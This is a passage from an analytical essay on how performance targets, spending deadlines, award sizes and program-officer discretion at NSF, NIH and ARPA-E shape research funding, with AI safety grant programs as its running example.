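NSF met the target once in these years, in the year it lowered the target. For fiscal 2026, it switched to a new measure, the average time to a decision, with a target of six months. It would have met that target in every year from 2021 to 2024. NSF says that the average improves accountability. This claim has some merit, because under the old measure nobody had a reason to hurry once a proposal had passed day 182, whereas now every additional month raises the average. In principle, this also discourages long deliberation over an unusual proposal that needs reviewers from three different fields.

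NSF acknowledges that too short a review period harms the quality of review. An earlier version of its goal for review time also called for NSF to keep merit review credible and efficient while meeting the deadline. However, the goal set a numerical target for speed but not for credibility, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a worker whose employer can measure only one of two tasks.

NSF's current measures of results are mostly counts too. The agency reports that its grantees deposited 59,976 research products, such as papers and datasets, in a public repository in fiscal 2025, up from 49,564 in 2021. It also counts startups in priority technologies, including AI, and trainees in its main fellowship and training programs. It plans to count patents as an indicator of its impact, although they are outputs by the distinction used here. NSF is still designing an agency-wide framework to measure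 the outcomes and impacts of its investments, and plans to try it on part of its portfolio in fiscal 2027, more than thirty years after Congress passed the law.

None of the measures in NSF's current plan is about AI safety. A paper on making AI systems safer counts as one research product, the same as a paper on making them more powerful, and a startup counts if it works on any kind of AI. Under these measures, a program officer for AI safety gets no credit for a project's importance to safety, but also faces no published safety target that would favor conventional work.

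### Whether program officers would respond like schools

The Texas studies are good evidence that output targets can change what public employees do, but weak evidence about program officers, whose situation is different. Each Texas school had its own rating, published in the local paper, and a bad one could lead to people losing their jobs. NSF's decision-time target covers all of its programs together, so one officer's slow proposals barely affect it. When NSF missed the target, it lowered the target and later replaced the measure, a mild consequence compared with closing a school.

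NSF's poor record is some evidence against displacement of the Texas kind. When staff manipulate a number, it usually looks good, as it did in the Texas districts, but NSF missed its target in four of the five years from 2020 to 2024. If officers had cared above all about the deadline, they could have declined more proposals quickly without a panel discussion. It's possible that they tried to meet it and had too few staff to succeed.

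Another target comes from a law that requires NSF to send a growing share of its research money to states and territories that have received little of it. The share rose from 15.9% in fiscal 2023 to 19.6% in 2024 and 20.5% in 2025, when the target was 16.5%. NSF credits the 2025 result to outreach and to targets it set for each directorate that year, but those directorate targets can explain at most the 0.9-point rise after 2024. Congress also wants this result for its own sake, so an officer who pursues it is following the agency's goals.

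NSF has the records to test whether its officers respond to counts. Under the old measure, a decision on day 181 counted as a success and one on day 183 as a failure. If officers were working to the target, decisions should have clustered just before day 182, and the cluster should have shrunk after NSF switched to measuring the average. If decisions did cluster, researchers could check whether officers had declined unconventional proposals to meet the deadline. Without such a test, the evidence on Texas principals applies to NSF program officers only by analogy.

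### What counting protects against

Counts also have benefits. NSF, for example, set some of its fiscal 2000 goals to keep its award system open to new people and new ideas. An officer with the discretion to fund the ninth-ranked proposal can use it to support a neglected problem or a friend's laboratory, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Publishing the share of awards that go to new investigators makes such favoritism harder to hide. This protection matters more in a small field such as AI safety, where many of the applicants, reviewers and officers probably know one another.

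Counts also expose idleness and delay. Applicants can see that NSF decided only 55% of proposals within 182 days in 2025 because NSF publishes the figure. If a funder published nothing, it could take a year over every proposal and each applicant would think the delay was bad luck. Similarly, Texas rated each school by its lowest-scoring group so that a school could not hide its failure to teach one group behind the scores of another. But the rule also gave schools the most reason to exempt that group's weakest students from testing.

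*Output steering in public organizations* argues that managers should measure what an organization produces and also pay attention to how it produces it. For inspectors, Huizinga and de Bree (2025), in *Balancing Between Extremes*, recommend using several indicators at once, so that no single means replaces the goal. An AI safety program could publish the share of awards to new investigators and the time to decision. Each year, outside experts could also read a sample of funded and declined proposals and judge whether the officer passed over something important. Their reading would be slower and more subjective than a count, but much harder for an officer to manipulate.

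## Spending deadlines and the number of awards

NSF publishes no paper quota for its program officers, but it does give them budgets. Public records show when an agency committed its money and how many awards it made, so two of the four pressures, the spending deadline and the wish to spread awards widely, should be visible there.

### The last week of the fiscal year

The best evidence on spending deadlines comes from government purchasing. *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (Liebman and Mahoney, 2017) studies contracts that US federal agencies signed between 2004 and 2009. An agency can't know in October what it will need by the following September, so a careful manager holds some money back for emergencies. If no emergency comes, the leftover money expires on September 30, so the manager prefers even a poor purchase to none.

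Agencies spent 4.9 times as much in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week of the rest of the year. The last week therefore accounted for 4.9/(51 + 4.9), or nearly 9%, of the year's spending, compared with about 2% if spending had been even.

The surge could be harmless, since Congress often passes budgets months late and large contracts take time to negotiate. Liebman and Mahoney therefore looked at quality, using the government's own ratings of 686 major information technology projects. Projects that began in the last week had 2.2 to 5.6 times higher odds of a lower rating. If half of the projects begun at other times fell below a given rating, 69% to 85% of last-week projects would fall below it.

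The same study also looked at the Department of Justice, which has special permission to keep unused money for later information technology purchases. Its technology spending did not jump in the last week of the year, and the few projects it started then were not rated worse than the others. This is only one department, and it may differ from other agencies in ways unrelated to its budget rules. Still, the result is what we would expect if expiring budgets cause the year-end problem elsewhere.

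### From contracts to grants

A fall in quality like the one in procurement is less likely for grants. An official with software money left in September has to find something to buy, but a program officer with grant money left can usually fund the next proposal on a list that reviewers have already rated. If that proposal is almost as good as the last one funded, the deadline does little harm. A hurried officer could still skip an unusual proposal to reach a simpler one.

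Congress gives NIH most of its grant money for one fiscal year, but NSF's main research account stays open for two, so NSF could legally obligate its 2026 research money until September 30, 2027. The deadline in NSF's December 2025 memorandum was therefore a year earlier than the law required. Quinn (2026) confirms in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* that NSF would not have had to return unspent money to the Treasury in 2026.

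In an ordinary year, NIH's awards don't show a September rush like the one in procurement. The Association of American Medical Colleges, whose members depend heavily on NIH, counted 63,099 awards in fiscal 2021, of which 5,477 came in September (AAMC 2026). That is 8.7%, about one month's share if NIH spread its awards evenly, whereas federal buyers spent a similar share of their money in a single week. More than a third of the awards did come after June. But most NIH awards are yearly payments on grants already under way, which fall due on set dates, so a rush among new grants might not show in the total.

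### How NIH ended 2025 and 2026

The last two fiscal years were unusual. In 2025 NIH ran about 44 days behind its usual pace, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026), partly because a new layer of political review held up awards that staff had already signed. AAMC (2026) reports that NIH then obligated $18.5 billion between July and September, more than half of what it had to commit that year.

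Fiscal year 2026 began with a government shutdown. By the end of November 2025, NIH had obligated about 5% of the amount it had obligated by that point in the two previous years. On July 31, 2026, it still had $10.6 billion in grant money left for the last two months of the fiscal year, according to AAMC's *Tracking NIH Awards in FY 2026* (2026). AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) reports that NIH obligated $6.6 billion in August and committed its entire grant budget in both fiscal years 2025 and 2026.

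These surges are much bigger than NIH's in 2021, and they happened under a real one-year deadline. They would be a good test of whether late grants are worse, but it is too early to tell because papers from grants awarded in September 2025 have barely begun to appear. Researchers will also have to separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the political review, which may have stopped some kinds of projects more often than others.

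The deadline visibly changed how NIH paid for grants. NIH usually pays for a project one year at a time, but as it rushed to commit its 2025 budget, it paid for many projects in full at the start, which it calls multiyear funding. It put an estimated $2.1 billion into new and renewed research project grants this way, more than double the 2024 amount, and most of the increase came in the last three months. Multiyear funding uses up a budget quickly because a single award can take four years' worth of money at once.

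The four pressures do not always push in the same direction. Each award takes staff time for reviews, budget checks and paperwork, so an officer who has to commit $10 million by Friday would rather make five awards than forty. The pressure to spread money pushes the officer toward forty. At NIH in 2025, the deadline had the stronger effect.

### Paying for four years at once

Suppose a program has $200 million a year, and every grant costs $500,000 a year for four years. If it pays year by year, it supports 400 grants at any time and starts 100 new ones each year. Now suppose it switches to paying the full $2 million for each new grant up front, while still making the yearly payments it promised on older grants.

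| Year | Owed to older grants | Left for new grants | New grants started |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | $150 million | $50 million | 100 |
| First | $150 million | $50 million | 25 |
| Second | $100 million | $100 million | 50 |
| Third | $50 million | $150 million | 75 |
| Fourth and later | none | $200 million | 100 |

The program starts 150 fewer grants over three years and then returns to its old rate. The loss falls entirely on people who apply during the switch. A researcher who applies with a new idea in the first year has a quarter of the usual chance of an award.

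NIH made only a partial switch. AAMC estimates that it paid in full for 25% of its new and renewed research project grants in 2025, up from 10% in 2024. Competitive awards of all kinds, both new grants and competing renewals, fell 19%. According to *Increased Use of Multi-Year Funding Reduces Chances of Research Ideas Being Funded* (2025), from the advocacy group ACT for NIH, the National Cancer Institute funded about 400 grants that year instead of the 700 it had expected. The Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration* (2026) says that NIH made fewer awards in 2025 than its average for the previous three years while spending more money, and that the new payment policy likely contributed.

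The deadline was not the only reason NIH switched to paying up front. The White House budget office had told NIH to do so more often, and NIH was already doing so in the first half of 2026, when no deadline was near. Congress had limited up-front funding in 2026 to the 2025 level, and NIH ended slightly below it, at $1.9 billion. Even so, competitive awards recovered to 15,680, only 2% below 2024. One likely reason is that the grants NIH had already paid off needed no money from the 2026 budget, as in the later rows of the table.

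Total awards kept falling anyway, from about 64,000 in 2024 to 58,500 in 2025 and 56,600 in 2026. AAMC's figures imply that about 7,000 of the 7,400 awards lost over the two years were yearly payments on existing grants, not new projects. A four-year grant that NIH pays for annually is counted four times, while one that it pays for up front is counted once. Cancellations also removed some awards. A change in an agency's payment schedule could therefore mislead anyone who uses the total number of awards to measure how widely the agency spreads its money.

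Paying up front also means a team doesn't depend on next year's budget, which could matter to a researcher whose subject may fall out of political favor. NSF has long paid for many of its grants this way. But the administration has proposed doing it for every new NIH award in 2027, according to ACT for NIH's *The Mounting Toll of Multi-Year Funding on American Biomedical Research* (2026). At that scale, the losses in the first rows of the table would be hard to avoid.

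### Why NSF didn't rush

An approaching September 30 does not always make agencies hurry to make awards. In August 2026, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) said NSF was 30–40% behind the previous year in getting money out. By mid-September it had made 6,200 grants, compared with 8,600 at the same point a year earlier and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that. Scott Delaney of Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal grants, told Quinn that, according to his contacts, the agency had effectively stopped making grants for the year.

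NSF ended the year with $1.4 billion of its research money withheld, according to a New York Times report summarized in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). That was about a fifth of the main research account, which was $7.18 billion by the figures in Widder (2026), in *IMHO*. An NSF spokesperson told the Times that the agency had moved the money to its own priorities, in line with the administration's. According to Representative Zoe Lofgren, NSF employees had earlier told her staff that they meant to spend the money and blamed the delay on a late budget (UA.News, *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research*).

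NSF's officers may still have felt a deadline, because the people who held the money back were above them. Congress had given NSF far more than the administration wanted. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* puts the Senate committee's bill for 2026 at $9.0 billion, $5.1 billion more than the request. Leaders who never wanted the money have little reason to spend it quickly, and its second year of availability let them wait.

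Liebman and Mahoney propose reducing wasteful spending by letting agencies keep the money they don't use. Carrying money over relieves the pressure to spend only if the program that saved the money keeps it. Managers at the Justice Department benefit because they expect to spend the savings themselves, but at NSF in 2026 the savings went to someone else's priorities. A program officer who saw a fifth of the research budget leave this way could reasonably commit everything as early as possible next time, even with two years to spend it.

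The law can also push agencies to spend. Common Dreams' *Trump Illegally Withheld Lifesaving Health Research Funds* reports that in October 2026 GAO found the health department had broken the law by withholding $78 million meant for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* describes plans by Lofgren, who is due to lead the House science committee, for laws that specify more closely how agencies spend. Such laws could get more money to researchers, but they could also give an officer less freedom to wait for a better proposal.

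### Many small awards or a few large ones

Suppose an AI safety program has $12 million and receives 120 proposals. It could fund ten of them at $1.2 million each, for a success rate of 8%, or forty at $300,000 each, for a success rate of 33%. The second option looks better in an annual report and means rejecting thirty fewer applicants.

Smaller grants can raise the success rate, but researchers don't necessarily spend less time seeking funding. Someone who needs $1.2 million has to win one large grant or four small ones. Winning one large grant at a success rate of one in twelve takes twelve proposals on average, and so does winning four small grants at one in three. The program has the same money and receives the same number of proposals either way, so each proposal brings in the same amount on average. The success rate quadruples but the money is no easier to get, so the rate is a poor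 target. NSF's order against across-the-board budget cuts suggests that it recognizes the temptation to raise the rate by shrinking awards.

Applicants want bigger grants for themselves but complain when few people win, and universities judge the health of their research partly by how many competitive awards they receive. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call spread its money through a limit per investigator.

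Members of Congress have reason to care how many places get money. In July 2026, the Office of Rep. Houlahan (2026) sent a letter pressing NSF and the White House budget office about delayed awards on behalf of Pennsylvania's research universities. Congress also tries to protect research fields. Widder notes that Congress told NSF not to cut any directorate more than 5% below its 2024 level, but that all six traditional research directorates fell below that floor.

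The Established Program to Stimulate Competitive Research (EPSCoR) is the most formal rule for spreading money. It is the source of the rising targets NSF must meet for states and territories that have received little of its money. A jurisdiction generally qualifies if it gets no more than 0.75% of NSF's research funding. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) includes a separate report on the program.

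EPSCoR can affect a program officer's choices directly because it shares the cost of some awards. Suppose an officer has $250,000 left and two equally good proposals for $500,000 each, one from Massachusetts and one from Wyoming. If EPSCoR pays half of the Wyoming grant, the officer can afford that one but not the other. This favors Wyoming, but it has no obvious effect on whether the funded research is conventional, since the Wyoming proposal might be the less conventional of the two.

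NSF is also spreading AI money by design. In August 2026, it announced a $100 million program of State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs, which will give researchers, students and educators access to computing power through partnerships among state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies. If all fifty states received equal shares, each would get $2 million, which would buy little computing by the standards of large AI companies. But the program's stated purposes include broader access and a trained workforce, so an officer who spread the money would be serving the program's goals. The hubs are not a safety program, although a safety researcher at a university with few computers might benefit from one.

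Spreading money this way would be harder to defend in a program meant to solve a specific technical problem. If preventing AI systems from deceiving their operators required one well-equipped team, dividing the money equally among the fifty states would please their congressional delegations without solving the problem. Whether AI safety research needs such concentrated funding is partly an empirical question about grants.

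### Does spreading harm research?

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked professors at the 150 American institutions with the most research funding to imagine receiving a grant, and randomly varied its size and length. The professors chose from five options for how the grant would change their work, including pursuing riskier projects, increasing the size of ongoing ones, and moving to projects less related to their current work.

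The larger the grant professors were offered, the more likely they were to choose expanding their existing work over something less related to it. This goes against the prediction that spreading money across smaller grants would favor extensions of existing methods. Longer grants made professors more willing to take risks, but only if they had tenure. A 15–30% change in a grant's size or length changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by only one or two percentage points.

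The grants were hypothetical, and the professors didn't have to win them, whereas a real applicant has to propose something a panel will like. The survey also asked what researchers would want to do, and a professor who wants to explore a new area with $300,000 may find that the experiment costs $1 million. In the example above, the two kinds of award differed fourfold, far more than the modest changes that Myers and Tham used to describe their effects. Still, their results make it hard to claim that small grants generally produce timid research.

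The design of a grant may matter mainly because it affects who applies, and this seems plausible for AI safety. A call for $300,000 awards might attract a mathematician who only needs to fund a student, while a group that wants to train large models to study how they fail would look elsewhere. The resulting portfolio would lean toward theory even if the officer had no preference for it.

Some evidence does favor concentration. Myers and Tham describe an earlier study by Azoulay and colleagues that compared elite biomedical scientists. Those with grants from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, produced more high-impact papers and more low-impact papers than those with NIH grants, and were more likely to change the direction of their research. A funder of unconventional work should hope for roughly these results. But the institute's grants were longer and less restrictive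 as well as larger, so the comparison can't show that size was responsible. On the other side, Myers and Tham cite a finding by Wu and colleagues that small teams produce a disproportionate share of disruptive science.

NSF may be able to test how award size affects research. According to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*, the agency says its new funding calls will allow "structured experiments in how NSF supports discovery," with a mix of short- and long-term goals. If NSF assigned award sizes at random among proposals of similar quality, it could compare what researchers did with larger and smaller awards. The administration also plans to put $1.5 billion over ten years into X-Labs, a program for major scientific challenges, which would give NSF a more concentrated kind of funding to compare with ordinary grants.

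Even if large grants produce better research on average, spreading money across more teams can be the right choice when nobody knows which approach will work. Suppose exactly one of ten ways to detect deception in an AI system can succeed. A program with $10 million could fund one team per approach at $1 million each, or two teams at $5 million each. Assume $5 million is always enough for a team with the right approach, and $1 million is enough with probability q.

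The ten small grants are sure to include the right approach, so the program succeeds with probability q. The two large grants succeed only if reviewers pick the right approach. If reviewers are guessing, they pick it 20% of the time, and the small grants are better whenever q is above 0.2. If the right approach is among the reviewers' top two choices 70% of the time, the small grants are better only when q is above 0.7.

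AI safety researchers still disagree about which problems matter most, so reviewers may be closer to guessing than they would be in an established field. That favors spreading money across more awards. The cost of experiments on large AI systems lowers q, which favors concentrating money in fewer awards. An officer could reasonably choose either, and no one could tell from the list of awards alone whether the officer had weighed these factors or just wanted a better success rate.

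The hedge also depends on the grants differing from one another. Forty awards in thirty states are still one bet if they all test the same idea. Anyone checking a safety portfolio for goal displacement can count approaches as well as awards, and be suspicious of years in which the number of awards rose sharply without a similar rise in the number of approaches.

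## What program officers fund when they can depart from reviewers

Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, used ARPA-E's records of the proposals it received between 2009 and 2015, including the rejected ones, which a list of awards would omit. ARPA-E's program directors, who do a program officer's job, can ignore the reviewers, but the agency still collects outside reviews of every full proposal. Goldstein and Kearney could therefore compare the projects the directors chose with those that would have been funded on scores alone.

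### How ARPA-E chooses projects

A newly hired program director designs a program around a technical target. The target of one early program was an electric car battery that cost $250 per kilowatt-hour or less, at a time when a typical lithium-ion system cost $800 to $1,200. Applicants first send a short concept paper, and the agency encourages some of them to write a full proposal. Outside experts score and comment on the full proposals, and applicants can reply to the comments. The program director reads all of this and recommends a list of projects to the head of the agency, who nearly always accepts it.

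Reviewers rated each full proposal from 1 to 5 on its impact on the agency's mission, its scientific and technical merit, the applicants' qualifications and the management plan. The overall score was the weighted average of these ratings. In most calls, the first three criteria had a weight of 30% each and the management plan 10%.

ARPA-E program directors serve three-year terms. The agency's founding law allows it to renew a term and to hire outside the civil service rules, but nobody can expect to make a career there. Goldstein and Kearney argue that directors therefore have no career reason to build a record of safe choices, which fits the theory of blame avoidance. But every director had the same kind of term, so comparing their records can't isolate the effect of short terms. The nine current and former staff members whom Goldstein and Kearney interviewed also described a culture that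 pushes directors to take risks, and an agency might be able to create that culture without short terms.

### Promoted projects

The battery program received 74 full proposals and funded nine. If the director had followed the average scores, the nine highest-scoring proposals would have won. Goldstein and Kearney call a project "promoted" if it won without scoring in the top nine. Each promoted project took the place of a proposal that did.

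They did this calculation separately for each program, using 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015 and had received $393 million in total. The share of projects that were promoted was 55% when they ranked proposals by average score, 52% by the lowest score any reviewer gave, and 47% by the highest. Only 27% of the projects would have won under all three rankings, and 28% would have lost under all three.

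Under strict ranking, no project would be promoted. If directors had ignored the scores completely, about 69% of funded projects would have been promoted, because ARPA-E rejected that share of full proposals. The actual figure is much closer to 69% than to zero. However, the measure ignores the size of the score difference. A director who funded the tenth-ranked battery proposal over a ninth-ranked one that scored 0.01 points higher would have promoted a project without meaningfully disagreeing with the reviewers. The average proposal had only three reviews, so many small differences in score must have been noise.

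Reviewers' opinions still counted. An extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with the 47 points it would have added if directors had followed the ranking. Several directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they ignored the scores and read the comments.

Directors also tended to fund proposals on which reviewers disagreed. Goldstein and Kearney estimate that a proposal with scores of 4.5, 3.5 and 2.5 would be about 14 percentage points more likely to be funded than one with three scores of 3.5, although the averages are the same. This result loses statistical significance when they leave out proposals with fewer than three reviews. A related result is more robust. Directors preferred proposals with a "champion", meaning at least one reviewer who rated them highly. Once Goldstein and Kearney took the highest score into account,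 a low score from another reviewer made no clear difference.

The ratings on separate criteria may be the best evidence against blame avoidance at ARPA-E. Directors' choices followed the ratings for merit and impact, but the ratings for qualifications and management had little or no relationship to which proposals won. A director worried about blame should instead favor experienced teams with solid management plans, since these are easy to defend if the project fails.

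Goldstein and Kearney also counted how often reviewers used each of fifteen words in their comments. Only "creative" predicted selection after they accounted for the average score. It passed the 1% significance threshold, but if the fifteen tests were independent, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵). Reviewers also used the word in only about 2% of reviews, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. More surprisingly, reviewers who called a proposal "risky" gave it higher scores on average. ARPA-E had asked for high-risk ideas, and its reviewers seem to have taken the request seriously, so reviewers aren't always cautious.

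None of this directly measures how conventional the proposals were. Reviewers can disagree about a proposal because it is unusual, or because only one of them noticed a mistake. Directors also wanted several different approaches to each target, so a director might have passed over a second excellent lithium proposal for a weaker one that used no lithium. That choice is good portfolio management and requires no particular willingness to take risks, but a reviewer who saw only a few proposals could not have made it.

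### How the promoted projects performed

Goldstein and Kearney checked whether each of the 165 projects had produced a publication, a patent application or a sign of commercial interest, such as private funding. Three quarters had produced at least one. After accounting for the program, the size of the award and the type of organization, promoted projects did about as well as the others. Departing from the reviewers therefore does not seem to have led to more failures.

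Two of the study's fifteen main comparisons were exceptions. Projects promoted despite a very low score from one reviewer were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application and 11 points less likely to produce any of the three results. Chance alone would produce roughly that many exceptions at the study's significance threshold. But if the pattern is real, directors should have paid more attention to reviewers who gave very low scores.

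Promoted projects were an estimated 5.5 percentage points less likely than the comparison projects to have a publication, with a margin of error from about 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. The records therefore rule out promoted projects doing drastically worse, but they don't show that the two groups did equally well.

Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see how the rejected high scorers would have done with ARPA-E's money, so they compared promoted projects only with other winners. And they stress that papers and patents are early signs of progress toward ARPA-E's goal of transforming the energy system, which will take decades. (Kearney also invests through a firm that supports some companies ARPA-E has funded, which the paper discloses.)

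### Discretion over NIH fellowships

At NIH, discretion compared less well with peer review. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, studied the F32, a fellowship for recent PhDs. They followed 14,276 people who applied between 1996 and 2008 and checked which NIH grants they had applied for and won by 2015. NIH staff use more discretion over fellowships than over large research grants, partly because a fellowship costs only around $60,000, which limits the loss from a mistake.

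An outside panel first scores the applications. Program officers at each institute then argue for their favorites in a meeting, and the staff jointly recommend a list to the institute's director. So the discretion in this study belongs to a group, whereas at ARPA-E it belongs mostly to one person.

Ginther and Heggeness reconstructed each cutoff with a method similar to Goldstein and Kearney's. If an institute funded ten fellowships in a round, they set the cutoff after the ten best scores. They called applicants "reached" if the institute funded them from outside the top ten, and "skipped" if they were in the top ten but not funded. Only 37.5% of the 701 funding rounds followed the scores exactly, and those rounds were small, with only about one in ten of all applicants.

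Ginther and Heggeness also tested whether staff departed from the scores more often near the spending deadline. NIH institutes usually award fellowships in three rounds a year and must spend their whole budget by the end of the year. If the deadline made staff depart from the scores, they should have done so more often in the last round, but the study found no significant difference between rounds. The deadline could still have affected which applicants staff picked, since a rushed officer could depart from the scores just as often but for worse reasons.

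They conclude that institutes use less discretion when money is tight. After rapid budget growth ended in 2002, staff were less likely to fund a low-scoring application. However, the share of rounds that followed the scores exactly also fell, from about 40% to 28% in 2006, which seems to suggest more discretion. Both could be true if more rounds had exceptions but there were fewer exceptions per round.

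Ginther and Heggeness matched applicants who were similar in age, field, degree and other respects, then compared their chances of eventually winning an NIH research project grant.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a later NIH research grant |
|---|---|
| Reached, compared with funded in order | 5.0 percentage points lower |
| Skipped, compared with funded in order | 5.1 percentage points lower |
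| Reached, compared with skipped | 5.1 percentage points lower |

In the last row, the skipped applicants did better than the reached applicants, even though only the reached applicants got a fellowship. Ginther and Heggeness conclude that peer review identifies promising scientists more accurately than staff do, and that institutes wanting to advance science efficiently should fund in order of score until the money runs out.

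But the rows don't fit together very well. If both groups did about 5 points worse than the applicants funded in order, they should have done about equally well. The estimates don't have to add up, because each comparison matches a different set of people, but here the mismatch is as large as the effect. Another set of results also suggests a smaller gap between the two groups. Compared with applicants who had poor scores and no fellowship, reached applicants were 7.8 points more likely to win an R01, NIH's standard research grant, and skipped applicants were 8.3 points more likely, a difference of half a point.

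Even equal outcomes would favor the reviewers' choices, though. The fellowship seems to help people's careers, so if the staff had chosen as well as the reviewers, the applicants they funded against the reviewers' ranking should have done better than those they passed over.

A more serious problem is that staff may skip people for good reasons that also predict success. The NIH's National Institute of General Medical Sciences says it considers an applicant's other research support in funding decisions. Suppose an applicant with an excellent score already has foundation money, and the institute gives its fellowship to someone who would otherwise have to leave science. The first applicant will probably have the better career. Ginther and Heggeness would count the institute's choice as a staff mistake, but it might be the best use of the money.

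Their study is evidence that staff judgment can be worse than reviewers'. It doesn't show whether staff were more cautious, because it also doesn't report whether the reached applicants proposed more conventional research than the skipped ones, or less.

### Risk taking and grant renewals

A program officer who simply follows reviewers' rankings could end up with a conventional portfolio if the reviewers are cautious. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for such caution in 103,164 cycles of R01 and equivalent grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2015. When a grant ends, the scientist can apply for another cycle, and a panel scores the request against others. NIH renewed 45.2% of the grants in the sample.

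The paper's current abstract defines risk taking as a scientist's choice beforehand to work on a project whose possible results are "wider, less well understood, or less well charted" than those of the alternatives. No agency records that choice, so the February 2025 text infers it in four ways from the papers each grant produced.

The first measure is extreme outcomes. Azoulay and Greenblatt rank a grant's papers by how often other scientists cited them, compared with papers of the same age, and measure the gap between the highest and lowest ranked. The second is disruption, which is high when later papers cite a paper but not the older work it cites, as though it had replaced that work. The third, pivoting, is how far the scientist moved from their own previous five years of research. The fourth, standing out, is how far the work was from what other NIH grantees in the same area were doing.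 For the last two, they count pairs of the subject terms that professional indexers attach to biomedical papers, looking for pairs that are new to the scientist or absent from other grantees' proposals.

They then compared renewal rates for the riskiest and safest tenths on each measure, adjusting for factors including the scientist's age, record, institution and field.

| Measure | Safest tenth, compared with the middle | Riskiest tenth, compared with the middle | Gap between them |
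|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | 5.1 points higher | 4.4 points lower | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | 8.9 points higher | 2.2 points lower | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | 4.1 points higher | 2.8 points lower | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | 2.7 points higher | 1.3 points lower | 4.0 points |

A gap of 9.5 points is large when fewer than half of grants get renewed. But on every measure, the bonus for the safest tenth is bigger than the penalty for the riskiest tenth. This is clearest for disruption, where the bonus makes up four fifths of the gap. The most disruptive grants also did better than somewhat less disruptive ones. So NIH panels may reward safe work more than they punish bold work, though either would give scientists a reason to play safe.

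#### Novelty is different from risk

Azoulay and Greenblatt found that novelty was rewarded in renewals about as much as risk taking was penalized. They count research as novel if it combines subject terms that scientists first put together within the previous three years.

Their example of the difference is Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's discovery that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers. The idea was very novel, since doctors had blamed stress and acid for decades, but it was fairly easy to test. Marshall drank the bacteria and got gastritis. A project can also be risky because it is hard to carry out, even when many people have had the same idea.

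An AI safety portfolio can be novel and still carry almost no risk, which matters when judging whether it is conventional. For example, a program could fund robustness tests on every new kind of AI model as soon as it came out. The projects would all be novel, and nearly all of them would produce a publishable result. An officer could truthfully describe this low-risk portfolio as cutting-edge.

However, Azoulay and Greenblatt cite an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which evaluators gave lower scores to more novel proposals. The two findings may be compatible, because a panel reviewing a renewal can see that the new idea has already led to papers, while a panel reviewing a first proposal has to take the idea on trust. AI safety programs are young, so most of their applicants are submitting first proposals.

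#### Whether the caution is excessive

Azoulay and Greenblatt offer several reasons to think NIH penalized risky work too heavily, though some caution may be justified because such work often fails. One reason is that, on most of their measures, the penalty was larger for new investigators and for more novel research. The result for novel research is statistically clear only for pivoting and standing out. A funder knows least about the value of work by new people in new areas, so it should be most willing to take a chance there.

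Patent citations are another reason to think that panels hold risky grants to a higher standard. If they do, the risky grants that get renewed should turn out better than the safe ones. Patents did cite papers from the riskier renewed grants more often on all four measures, although the result for extreme outcomes reversed after Azoulay and Greenblatt accounted for how productive the earlier grant cycle had been.

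They also checked scientists who had told NIH in advance that they would change direction. The penalty for pivoting was about the same size for these scientists as for the others, even though a panel had approved the change. I find this one of the more worrying results for a field like AI safety, which needs people to move into it from elsewhere. A reviewer who likes a robotics researcher's plan to study loss of control can't promise that the next panel will like it too.

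#### What the renewals can't show

Azoulay and Greenblatt say they measured associations, not causes. Because their measures are based on results, a lucky project can look like an ambitious one. They also had no data on unfunded applications, and they left out grants that led to no papers, which probably include some of the riskiest. Both gaps would make the true penalty larger than their estimate. Some scientists may not have applied for renewal, but in 2015 NIH funded 34.5% of renewal applications and 35.9% of the grants in the sample that year were renewed, which suggests that most grantees did apply.

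The study is better evidence about reviewers than about program officers. NIH institutes mostly fund R01s in the order of the panel's scores, so staff have less room to impose their own caution than they do with fellowships. This supports the rival explanation for conventional portfolios, which is that reviewers prefer conventional work. Officers may still contribute, because institute directors can fund out of order, and NIH staff run the panels and decide what reviewers should look for. Azoulay and Greenblatt suggest that officials may feel pressure to show politicians steady success, which is very close to the theory of blame avoidance. Their data can't separate the effect of this pressure from that of the reviewers' own preferences.

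Averaging reviewers' scores may be part of the problem. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores. The researchers preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed, but funding agencies typically use a simple average, which ignores disagreement. For example, a project with scores of 5, 5 and 2 averages 4.0 and would lose to one with three scores of 4.1. If the scientists on a panel would rather fund the first project, averaging makes the panel more cautious than its members are.

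### Why the findings conflict

Goldstein and Kearney found that results were not clearly worse when officials departed from the reviewers, while Ginther and Heggeness found that the reviewers' choices did better. Sample size explains some of this conflict. Ginther and Heggeness found a shortfall of 5 percentage points among more than 14,000 people, which Goldstein and Kearney could not have detected with 165 projects. Discretion could have led to slightly worse results at both agencies.

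The officials were also doing different jobs. An ARPA-E director, working almost alone, picks a set of projects to reach one technical target and leaves after a few years. NIH staff pick individual people in a meeting where everyone has to defend their favorites, and they can stay for decades, as Ginexi did. The meeting could make officials more cautious or just help them catch mistakes.

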